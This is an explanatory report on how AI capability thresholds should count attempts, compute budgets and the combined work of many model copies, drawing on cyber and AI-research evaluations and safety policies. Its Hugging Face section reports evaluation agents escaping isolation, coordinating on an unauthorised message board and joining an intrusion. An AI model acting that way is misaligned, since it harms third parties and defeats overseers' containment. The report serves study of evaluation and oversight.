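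In practice, the company relied heavily on demonstrated successes. It gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and a set of standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 subagents. Human experts supervised but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra had a working exploit chain after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack. In a separate evaluation, it took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user account.

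OpenAI gives no success rate for either evaluation, and for exploits it doesn't really need one. An exploit that took 41 hours to develop works as well as one that took an hour, and failed attempts on a private copy alert nobody. Repeated attempts are less useful for meeting the threshold's requirement of "many", which refers to the number of targets. More attempts at the same browser can't show that a model would succeed against other systems. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in Irregular's suite of real software and hardware, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI nevertheless judged that the evidence as a whole met the threshold.

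OpenAI had begun to act before it reached that judgement. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published three and a half weeks earlier, it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Asking whether a capability can be ruled out suits a search for the most a model can do, because no number of failed attempts can prove that the next one will fail. But this also means a developer can never rule out a capability by testing alone, and has to decide at some point that the remaining chance is small enough.

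OpenAI's biological thresholds differ in that they mention the user's expertise. At the High level, a model can give meaningful help to a "novice" who wants to create a known severe threat. At the Critical level, it can help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or complete the whole engineering process without human intervention. These definitions don't include a number of attempts either, but the user's expertise affects how much repeated attempts would help. A novice with thirty different answers to a laboratory problem may be unable to tell which is right, and testing each one takes time and materials, while an expert could reject many of them at a glance.

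OpenAI also expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help across several steps of a biological project, so it is less concerned about a single response that gets past one layer of its defences. If every step has to go right, a test that counts one success in many attempts as a pass will overstate the danger, unless the attacker can check and retry each step separately.

### Three successes in ten

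The first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, so whether it "can" complete the attack depends on what "can" means. If its true success rate is 30%, it has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. The Codex estimator gives 92% from the same ten results.

Both figures look more precise than ten attempts can justify. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%. At the lower end, five attempts would have a 29% chance of at least one success, and at the upper end they would almost certainly produce one. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 later completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts. The difference between 2 and 3 successes is very weak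 evidence of which model is better at the attack, and both models pass if the rule is one success in ten.

The three successes establish that the weights are sufficient for the whole attack, because completing 32 dependent steps by luck alone is very unlikely. Even if a random choice were right half the time at every step, all 32 would be right only about once in four billion attempts. In this sense, Mythos Preview can take over the network, and more attempts would only measure how often it succeeds.

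A threshold about harm requires a prediction about other networks, and the 83% is much less reliable for that because all ten attempts were on the same simulated network. If a model would succeed in 30% of attempts at any similar company, at least one of five attempts at a company would succeed 83% of the time. But if 30% of companies have weaknesses that the model always finds, and the rest have none it can use, five attempts at a randomly chosen company would succeed only 30% of the time, the same as one attempt. Ten runs on one network can't show which case is closer to the truth. Ten runs spread over ten different networks, with some repeats on each, would start to show this.

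### When failed attempts are costly

The 83% figure also holds only if the attacker can keep trying after a failure. On a live network, defenders may shut the attacker out after a failed attempt. If half of failed attempts lead to a lockout, a model with a 30% success rate has only a 46% chance of succeeding within five attempts, and further attempts add almost nothing. If one in ten does, the chance is 73%. This is a serious objection to using pass@k for attacks on a particular, well-defended target.

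The objection is weaker when attackers don't care whom they hit. A criminal group that tries a hundred similar companies once each, with a 30% success rate, would expect about thirty successes, and an alarm at one company doesn't necessarily protect the next. The objection is weaker still when attackers search for exploits, which they can do in private. In these cases, a large k realistically describes what an attacker would do.

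Developers can also make repeated attempts harder for anyone who uses a model through their servers. OpenAI relies on refusals, blocks and account bans to slow down people who keep probing for biological information, and its cyber safeguards are meant to catch attackers who spread their attempts over several sessions or accounts. In one test of these defences, an automated attacker gets n attempts to obtain harmful help, and OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists all n. This is pass^n with each resisted attempt counted as a success. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts has a 37% chance of resisting all of a hundred. If a ban stopped the attacker after five attempts, the model would have a 95% chance of resisting them all.

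### When attempts are not independent

The formula for pass@k also ignores what attackers learn from their failures. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly leave out methods in which a model reflects on an earlier attempt, repairs code after seeing an error, or adjusts a prompt that the target refused. In a real intrusion, a failed attempt may leave the attacker with a stolen password or control of one machine. Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, so an attacker who could resume from there would often have only the last third of the attack left. Such an attacker's chance of succeeding within five attempts could be higher than the 83% that the formula gives for five separate ones.

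Dependence can also work in the other direction. If a model fails because it misunderstands something about the target, most of its later attempts will probably repeat the mistake. A fixed success rate for each target already allows for this, but a tester who estimates the rate on easy targets will be too optimistic about hard ones.

### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, even a process with no skill succeeds. A random guesser with ten attempts at a four-option multiple-choice question has a 94% chance of being right at least once. Taking the most common of 32 answers, as OpenAI did for its biology questions, avoids this problem, because random guessing is no more likely to produce the right answer than any particular wrong one.

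METR lists several warning signs that a score may reflect luck, including a model sometimes succeeding on very hard tasks and large variation between runs of the same task, such as scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10. Either sign can also have another explanation, such as a fault in the task or a model that finds a good approach only occasionally.

A result reached by luck can still count, since a guessed password opens an account just as well as one the attacker worked out. But if a simple program could guess the password in the same number of attempts, the model has added nothing to the danger. A tester can check this by giving a random guesser or an existing hacking tool the same number of attempts and the same checker, then counting only the model's advantage over it.

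Without a limit on the number of attempts, k, this standard would count almost everything as a capability. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so in principle unrestricted sampling could eventually produce any text that fits within its length limit, including a working exploit for any program with a suitable flaw. But the expected wait might be longer than the age of the universe. To describe a real danger, a tester has to choose a number of attempts that an attacker could make and check.

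## The view that a capability holds only at a stated budget

A tester has to choose how many attempts to allow, and can include that choice in the claim. On this view, "the model can take over a small company network" is incomplete unless it states how much computation, money and time the model may use. No model that AISI tested could finish "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A laboratory that stopped every run at 10 million tokens would have concluded that the same models could not finish it, which would be correct for that budget but not for a large enough one.

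### Why spending belongs in the claim

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) writes in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that for years developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones, so training compute was a fair guide to ability. Now they also use more inference compute on each request. Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference compute on a task can help as much as a 3- to 10-fold increase in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic) performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute. Such a model has two very different levels of ability, depending on how much inference compute its user uses.

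Ord says that gains from extra inference compute often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and that they are largest on tasks with verifiable answers and tasks that take people a long time. He suggests that regulators could rely more on tests of what models can do, "assuming significant inference compute budgets".

AISI came to a similar position through its own testing. Its *More compute, more capability* describes capability as a curve of a model's success against its token budget. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is only a lower bound. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers report results over a range of budgets and compare models at the same budget. The full curve shows what people with little money could achieve as well as what a well-funded group could.

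OpenAI researcher Noam Brown agrees. In a 2026 conference talk, *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, he proposes the same kind of curve and wants developers to update their safety frameworks for "realistic high-compute use". METR (2026), in a note on measures of ability, is more reserved. It usually reports scores at one fixed level of spending, and considers this enough for most purposes if scores reliably level off at a fairly low cost. The case for curves is therefore strongest on tasks like hacking, where AISI found that most models were still improving at its largest budgets, and weak on AISI's medical questions, where they stopped improving early.

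### How a ranking can reverse

A score at a single budget doesn't show how much a model improves as the budget grows. For example, hypothetical model A solves half of a set of tasks at $1 per task and gains 5 percentage points each time the budget grows tenfold. Hypothetical model B solves only 20% at $1 per task but gains 20 points with each tenfold increase.

| Budget per task | Model A | Model B |
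|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50% | 20% |
| $10 | 55% | 40% |
| $100 | 60% | 60% |
| $1,000 | 65% | 80% |

Model A is better below $100 and model B is better above it. Suppose a safety threshold requires 70% success. B reaches it at about $320 per task, while A would need $10,000, if its curve continued that far. A regulator who tested both at $10 would find both below the threshold, with A closer to it, and might watch A more carefully. That would be a mistake if likely attackers can spend $1,000, but reasonable if the regulator is worried about casual users with a few dollars.

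### What a complete threshold states

The imaginary threshold from the start of this report, "able to take over a small company network without human help", could be completed by requiring the model to take over at least half of 20 networks it has not seen before, spending up to $2,000 on each, in no more than ten separate attempts, within three days, and with no sign of success except what it can observe in the network itself. This version specifies the tasks, the success rate, the spending, the split between serial and parallel work, the time and the checker, and changing any one of these can change whether a model meets the threshold.

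The unit of the budget matters when models differ in size. A model with ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) needs roughly ten times as much computation per token, so an equal token budget favours the larger model. An equal FLOP budget removes that advantage but has little relevance to a criminal who pays by the token. A dollar budget best reflects the criminal's limits, although prices also include the seller's profit or subsidy. A token budget should also make clear whether it includes the text the model reads as well as the text it writes. McFadyen and colleagues count both.

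The same token budget can give different results depending on how the tester divides it. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens, and found that the better choice depended on the benchmark and the size of the budget. Time limits also restrict the choice. A copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs more than two days to write 10 million, while ten copies running in parallel can write a million each in under six hours.

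The threshold has to specify the checker because a model that learns whether each answer is correct can keep searching until it succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback most realistic where a checker already exists, as with running code or formal proofs, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning. They also count a task as within a model's capability only if at least two independent runs solve it, to exclude lucky successes.

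Partial versions of such a threshold already exist. AISI labels one of its cyber time horizons with the task suite, an 80% success rate and a budget of 2.5 million tokens, so a reader can at least see that a different budget might give a different horizon.

### Budgets for different attackers

One way to choose the budget is to consider who might misuse the model. The table below uses invented dollar amounts and assumes that each attempt takes 10 million tokens at $1 per million, or $10. It shows the chance of at least one success on a task that the model solves once in a thousand independent attempts and on one that it solves once in a million.

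| Attacker | Budget | Attempts | Solved 1 time in 1,000 | Solved 1 time in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | $100 | 10 | 1% | 0.001% |
| Criminal group | $20,000 | 2,000 | 86% | 0.2% |
| State | $10 million | 1 million | Almost 100% | 63% |

In this example, the easier task is out of reach for most hobbyists but not for the criminal group, and only the state has a good chance at the harder one. The calculation assumes that every attacker can recognise a success. A state with hired experts can do this more easily, so the real difference may be larger than the table shows.

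A capability can be more dangerous when it needs a smaller budget, because more people can use it. A very large number of people can afford a capability that costs $100. If it costs $10 million, only a few organisations can afford it, and some of them could get the same result by hiring specialists. A developer might therefore accept a capability that requires a state's budget but not one that a hobbyist could afford.

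Typical customer spending is a poor guide to what an attacker would spend. Ord points out that someone who needs high performance on only a few tasks can spend perhaps 100,000 times the usual amount on each. He applies this to stolen model weights. A thief who wants to run a large commercial service still has to pay for all the inference, which makes the theft less valuable. But a thief who wants information about chemical or biological weapons needs only a few good answers, and with heavy spending on inference, more models could supply them.

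### How many runs a developer can afford

The developer may have the largest budget of all, since it already owns or rents the computers that trained the model. The calculation is simplest for a dense model, which uses all N of its parameters for every token. Producing one token takes about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes about 6N operations per token, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust every parameter. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations, and the same amount of computation spent on inference produces

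6ND / 2N = 3D tokens.

The compute used to train a model on 15 trillion tokens would be enough for 45 trillion tokens of inference, whatever the model's size. That is 4.5 million runs of 10 million tokens each. With that many independent attempts, the developer would have about a 99% chance of at least one success at the one-in-a-million task. With 1% of the compute, or 45,000 runs, the chance would be about 4%.

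Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, makes a similar comparison but omits the factors of 6 and 2 for simplicity. Using round figures of 10 trillion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, he finds that deployment overtakes pre-training in total compute after 10 billion answers. Including the two factors raises that number to 30 billion.

If the developer spread the 4.5 million runs over 90 days, it would produce about 5.8 million tokens per second, the output of about 116,000 copies each writing 50 tokens per second. The real number depends on the hardware, which may be less efficient at generating text than at training. Ord quotes a much higher estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies of it.

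The budget per task also determines how many copies can do the task at once. Ord notes that if a model needs 100 times as much inference compute to reach a given level, its developer can apply it to only 1% as many tasks. If each run needs a billion tokens instead of 10 million, the 4.5 million runs become 45,000. A claim that a model can do a job therefore implies a much smaller workforce if the budget is a billion tokens than if it is 10 million.

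### The price of a person

A budget can also be based on what a human would charge for the same work. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, the 20 hours of expert work in "The Last Ones" would cost $2,000. The spending limit in the completed threshold came from this figure. At $1 per million tokens, $2,000 would pay for 66 runs of 30 million tokens each.

This budget grows with the task instead of staying fixed. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that bigger tasks need more compute, roughly in proportion to their size, much as they need more human hours. A model that uses more compute on a bigger task is not necessarily making up for a lack of skill. But a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first, so a model may appear unable to do them when it has only run out of tokens.

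AISI's rough figures are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. At the invented prices, an hour's work would cost a few dollars with a model and $100 with a person, but a week's work would cost thousands of dollars with either. A budget equal to the human cost would therefore be generous for short tasks and could be tight for long ones.

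This rule suits questions about jobs, because an employer has little reason to use a model that costs more than a worker. It is less suitable for questions about danger. Experts may refuse to help a criminal at any normal wage, so the criminal may be willing to pay ten times as much to use a model. An attack that nobody has managed to carry out may also have no human price. Ord expects that the first "human-level" systems might cost more than human workers for a while, which would give researchers time to study them and policymakers a chance to see demonstrations. A rule based only on human cost would not count those systems during that period, when an early warning would be most useful.

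### Laws that count training compute

Most existing legal thresholds for advanced models measure training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. SB 53, California's AI safety law, uses 10^26 FLOP together with a revenue test for the developer, and New York's RAISE Act also uses 10^26. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares such thresholds and finds that none attaches an obligation to inference.

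The EU AI Act counts some inference towards its training compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, quotes the Act's definition of cumulative training compute, which includes work done to improve a model "prior to deployment", such as generating synthetic data. If a developer runs a thousand attempts at each of many problems, those attempts count when it trains the model on the best answers, but not when it sells them to a customer after release.

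Lawmakers had good reasons to choose training compute. The article notes that developers can estimate it before training and regulators can verify it afterwards, and that a high threshold spares small companies and universities. It recommends using the threshold only as a filter that prompts closer examination. Ord adds that a training threshold regulates dangerous objects, whereas one that included inference would depend on how each person used the object. The same model could then be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another.

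How much the laws miss depends on how well inference can replace training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, would need about 25 times as much inference to match one at the threshold. An attacker with a few important tasks could probably afford that. But the paper also finds that the gains from extra inference level off and that models with more training compute score higher at every inference budget, so the most capable systems should still be above the threshold.

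Training compute therefore remains a reasonable way to decide which models to examine first, as long as the examination uses realistic inference budgets. The EU comes closer to this than California. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice details how developers of the most advanced models can meet the AI Act's requirements, and according to Ord, it obliges them to account for inference compute. Article 51 of the Act also lets the EU's AI Office designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Ord says that California's SB 53 would not allow regulators to switch to capability-based thresholds.

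He considers a compromise in which a law covers all models above 10^26 FLOP, plus models above 10^24 FLOP that have had extra training to make good use of inference. This would cover some of the systems that current laws miss, but regulators would have to decide what counts as such training, and the rule would be less simple than a single threshold.

### Who sets the budget, and for how long

Critics can reply that there is no natural choice of budget, so a budgeted threshold only shifts the argument from what the model can do to which budget to use. For some tasks the choice hardly matters, because the success rate soon stops rising as the budget grows. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more compute still lets a model solve harder tasks. Where the success rate keeps rising, the regulator has to decide which attackers it wants to guard against. That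 decision is partly political, but testers who set a token limit without explaining it also make that decision, without discussing it.

Testing at the chosen budget may be harder than choosing it. Nobody will spend $10 million on each task in a test to match what a state could spend. AISI is developing ways to forecast results at high budgets from cheaper runs, but these forecasts may be unreliable where they matter most. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) observes that some models now keep improving with more compute per task than they used in training, and thinks this makes dangerous-capability tests much harder. A tester who cannot afford the full budget should report a lower bound and an estimate, and leave a margin between the estimate and the threshold.

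Developers also have an incentive to report results at whichever budget suits their audience. The developer of the hypothetical model B could report 40% at $10 to a safety regulator and 80% at $1,000 to customers, and both figures would be true. This would be harder if developers had to publish the whole curve of results against budget, or if a rule set the same budget, number of attempts and checker for every developer before testing began.

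A sum of money also buys more inference each year as prices fall. If the price per token fell tenfold, B's score at $10 would rise from 40% to 60% without any change to its weights. Similarly, a fixed threshold for training compute covers more models over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In its median forecast, a threshold set at one-tenth of the largest training run to date would instead cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

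A moving threshold of that kind keeps a regulator's workload stable, but it is poorly suited to assessing misuse risk. An attack that costs $1,000 does not become less harmful when someone else trains a larger model. If the budget represents what a criminal group can spend, a model that crosses the threshold because tokens got cheaper has become more dangerous, and the developer should test it again and strengthen its safeguards. If the weights are published, the developer can't withdraw the model after the price falls, so it would have to test at $100 before release to learn what $10 might buy a few years later.

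## The view that the combined work of all copies is what matters

Supporters of this view want thresholds to track the combined effect of all running copies of a model. They compare the copies to engineers. One additional competent engineer would make little difference to a laboratory, but 100,000 hired at once might speed up its research enormously, even if none was better than the first.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds whose joint performance, across many general fields, far exceeds that of any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Bostrom expected the collective form to do best on problems that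 split easily into parts, and the speed form on problems that need a long series of steps.

A thousand copies of a model have the same pass@1 as one copy, so tests of single attempts don't reflect how many copies are running. Bostrom argued that each of three forms of superintelligence (speed, collective and quality) could, in time, create the other two. If he is right, a developer could put a very large number of moderately skilled copies to work on AI research and end up with a much smarter model. A threshold that measured only the quality of one copy would not be crossed until the smarter model existed.

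### General ability spread over a group

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind apply a similar idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. They argue that AGI may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it, which they call a "patchwork AGI".

According to Tomašev and colleagues, a group of agents can have a capability that none of its members has. Their example is producing a financial report. A coordinating agent asks one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures, and a third to analyse the trends by running code. It then combines the results.

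They expect companies to use such groups because a leading model costs too much for most tasks. Cheaper specialist agents would do the work instead, with software sending each task to a suitable one. The network could gain general ability gradually, as more specialists join, or suddenly, when someone introduces better coordinating software. Neither would require training a new model, so a rule that required tests only after training would miss the change.

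The argument applies only partly to copies of one model. A patchwork gets its breadth from members with different skills, but copies share the same weights and so the same gaps. Copies can still be given different tools and instructions, which Tomašev and colleagues note leads to specialisation. But a single copy with a search engine, a document reader and a programming tool might be able to write the financial report alone. In that case, the benefit in the example comes more from the tools than from the number of agents. Single agents have also improved since 2025. Tomašev and colleagues cited time horizons below three hours for most models, while METR's later estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were much longer.

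Copies have some advantages as a workforce. Tomašev and colleagues point out that digital agents can exchange information very quickly, and that one coordinator can in principle deal with all of them directly, without layers of managers. They also think agents built on the same base model are less likely to work at cross purposes. Researchers disagree about how much each additional copy adds.

Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a patchwork AGI by checking whether a network routinely solves tasks that no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields. They would also look for stable groups of agents that exchange a lot of information. They accept that there may be no clear moment when a patchwork AGI emerges, so regulators might have to monitor how fast the group's abilities grow as well as whether they have passed a threshold. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026),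 which builds on their argument, describes a gap between verifying that each agent is safe and assuring that the whole system is.

### What the AI research thresholds count

Developers have come closest to adopting the fourth view in their thresholds for AI research. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

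Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches the Critical level if it shows either an early sign or a late sign. The early sign is a research-scientist agent with superhuman ability. The late sign is progress equal to a whole model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. While the early sign describes one agent, the late sign and the High level describe total effects, and OpenAI doesn't limit how many copies may contribute to them.

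*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI doesn't explain how a superhuman research scientist would differ from current models, which are already superhuman at some narrow tasks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, so the wording may change soon.

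Anthropic once had a threshold based on the work of one junior employee, which its 2025 policy defined as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. In February 2026, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this threshold, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model instead crosses the threshold if it could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Anthropic also considers the threshold crossed if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. More staff or more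 compute would not count as automation.

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years of normal progress in one year. In its illustration, training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms improve threefold, which together are worth 9 times as much compute. At double the rate, one year of progress would be worth 81 times as much compute (9 × 9).

AI can therefore double the pace of research without crossing this threshold. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, and the tools bring it back to the old rate. Anthropic revised its policy in July to make clear that this would not count, because the slowdown from other causes might keep cancelling the gains from AI. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

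Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, though Google doesn't say how much faster. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google expects acceleration to come from "systems of models integrated with workflows, rather than the model alone". A thief who stole only the weights would lack the rest of the system, which is one reason Google recommends less costly security at the acceleration level than at the automation level.

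| Clause | What it describes | How it treats copies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Total effect: an assistant for every researcher | No limit |
| OpenAI, Critical, early sign | One agent: a superhuman research scientist | One agent |
| OpenAI, Critical, late sign | Total effect: five times the 2024 pace | No limit |
| Anthropic, replacement | Ability to replace the entire research staff | Limited by cost, within a factor of five |
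| Anthropic, acceleration | Total effect: twice the earlier pace | No limit |
| Google, automation | Ability to replace a research team | Limited by cost, roughly equal |
| Google, acceleration | Total effect: substantially faster progress | No limit |

None of the clauses specifies a number of copies, but the cost limits restrict it indirectly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a researcher costs $1 million a year and tokens cost $1 per million. At equal cost, as in Google's clause, one researcher's salary would buy a trillion tokens a year, enough for about 630 copies to write 50 tokens a second continuously. Anthropic's factor of five would allow about 3,200 copies per researcher. Both numbers would be lower if the budget also had to cover the text the copies read. A model could therefore meet either clause even if one copy did far less than one researcher, as long as the work could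 be divided among hundreds or thousands of copies.

### Measuring a change of pace

The acceleration clauses require a measure of progress. Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, and compares how fast its models' scores rise now with how fast they rose before. The effect of all the copies doing research is therefore measured by how well the next model does on tests. This is reasonable for AI research, because the work is meant to produce better models.

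The productivity of individual researchers is a poor substitute. If programming takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic has reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a note published by METR, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies that coding agents have more than doubled the output of individual researchers. Anthropic's overall progress could still speed up by less than that, since experiments also need chips and time.

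When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the model's system card gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

A larger outside study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), soon followed. A small team spent 11 weeks examining data on training compute, staffing, and released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main result, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

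The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports an increase of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had earlier given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

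These results don't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its twofold threshold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other laboratories. The choice of models matters because Anthropic's clause refers to progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" without specifying whether this means Anthropic's own models or the whole field's.

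The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress it saw before AI contributed significantly, and METR acknowledges that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If progress in an earlier period was 20% faster than METR's baseline, a 1.9-fold increase would be about 1.6-fold when measured against that period.

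The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. Anthropic requires the pace to double overall, with automation as a plausible and substantial cause, but doesn't require AI to double it alone.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic appears to have already crossed the threshold, judging from the report and the policy. METR was more cautious in its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

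Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a reply in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stands relative to its own policy.

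Under that policy, Anthropic must obtain an outside review if its models have crossed the threshold and it has redacted important parts of its risk report. Outside review matters more for an outcome threshold than for a benchmark, because another laboratory can repeat a benchmark but cannot observe how fast Anthropic's research is moving.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest case of harm from many agents at once was in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its *Brief independent investigation*, published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

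The incident started a dispute about OpenAI's thresholds. At the time, the company rated its newest model, GPT-5.6, only High in cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if the incident did not reach the Critical level, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. The article also included the view that the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw. In its later assessment of Astra, OpenAI described the Critical level as what a model can do "with the right tools and access". This description leaves open whether the work of 700 agents counts as something the model can do.

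A test of one agent could have revealed some of this ability, such as the technical skill the agents needed to carry out an intrusion. But a few attempts may not be enough. Suppose each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way in, and none of them communicated. Ten test attempts would have had a 1% chance of producing a success, while 1,200 agents would have had a 70% chance of at least one. In that case, the number of agents explains the result, and the tester could have predicted it by estimating pass@1,200.

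Pass@k leaves out communication, which can let one agent's discovery help hundreds of others. A single-agent test could not have shown how the group would share discoveries or recruit new members.

A tester could still have examined part of this behaviour cheaply by giving one agent a message board with prepared messages proposing an attack. About 58% of the agents in the incident took part. If a single agent had joined at the same rate in the test, it would almost certainly have joined at least once in ten runs. But the tester would have had to think of the message board in advance. Agents might also respond differently to prepared messages than to a real group that reacts to them.

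Although 700 agents took part in the attack, it may not have needed that many. A handful may have done the essential work while the rest repeated it. To find out, researchers would have to compare one long run, 1,200 isolated runs and 1,200 communicating runs, all with the same total compute and inside a secure simulation. If the communicating agents succeeded far more often, a test of single agents would have missed a real group capability. If all three did about equally well, the test's main fault would have been that it allowed too little compute.

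Supporters of the fourth view care less about the result than about the fact that OpenAI was already running 1,200 agents. Hugging Face suffered the attack whether or not one agent could have carried it out. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident as one reason to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20% extra compute. Such a safeguard has to cover all the copies, and a threshold based on one copy doesn't indicate how many there might be.

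### The model and the chips

The most basic objection is that the combined effect of all copies depends on the developer's chips as well as the model. Suppose two companies have identical weights, but one can run 1,000 copies and the other can run a million. It might be that only the second company can double the pace of its research. It seems odd to conclude that its model has a capability that the other company's identical model lacks.

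Supporters can reply that the second company does pose a greater risk, and that a threshold should trigger safeguards where the risk is. The word "capability" then describes a company together with its models and data centres. This definition works well for safeguards on a developer's own research, but badly for protecting weights from theft. If a state with enough chips to run a million copies stole the smaller company's model, it could achieve what the smaller company could not. To decide how well to guard the weights, a developer has to ask what the most capable likely thief could do with them, so it has to consider budgets again, as in the third view.

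Anthropic tries to isolate the acceleration caused by automating research by excluding any that comes from more compute. This distinction is clear enough when the extra chips train a larger model, but much less clear when they run more copies of a model that does research, because the laboratory is then adding compute and automating its work at the same time. METR's finding that training compute did not cause the acceleration doesn't resolve this, since it leaves out the compute Anthropic uses to run its research assistants.

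### How late the evidence comes

Total effects also take time to measure. If research doubles in speed and the laboratory needs a year to confirm it, two years of normal progress will have happened by then. METR measured an acceleration that began around October 2025 and published its result 13 months later. OpenAI's late sign would take even longer to confirm, because the fivefold pace must last for several months before it counts.

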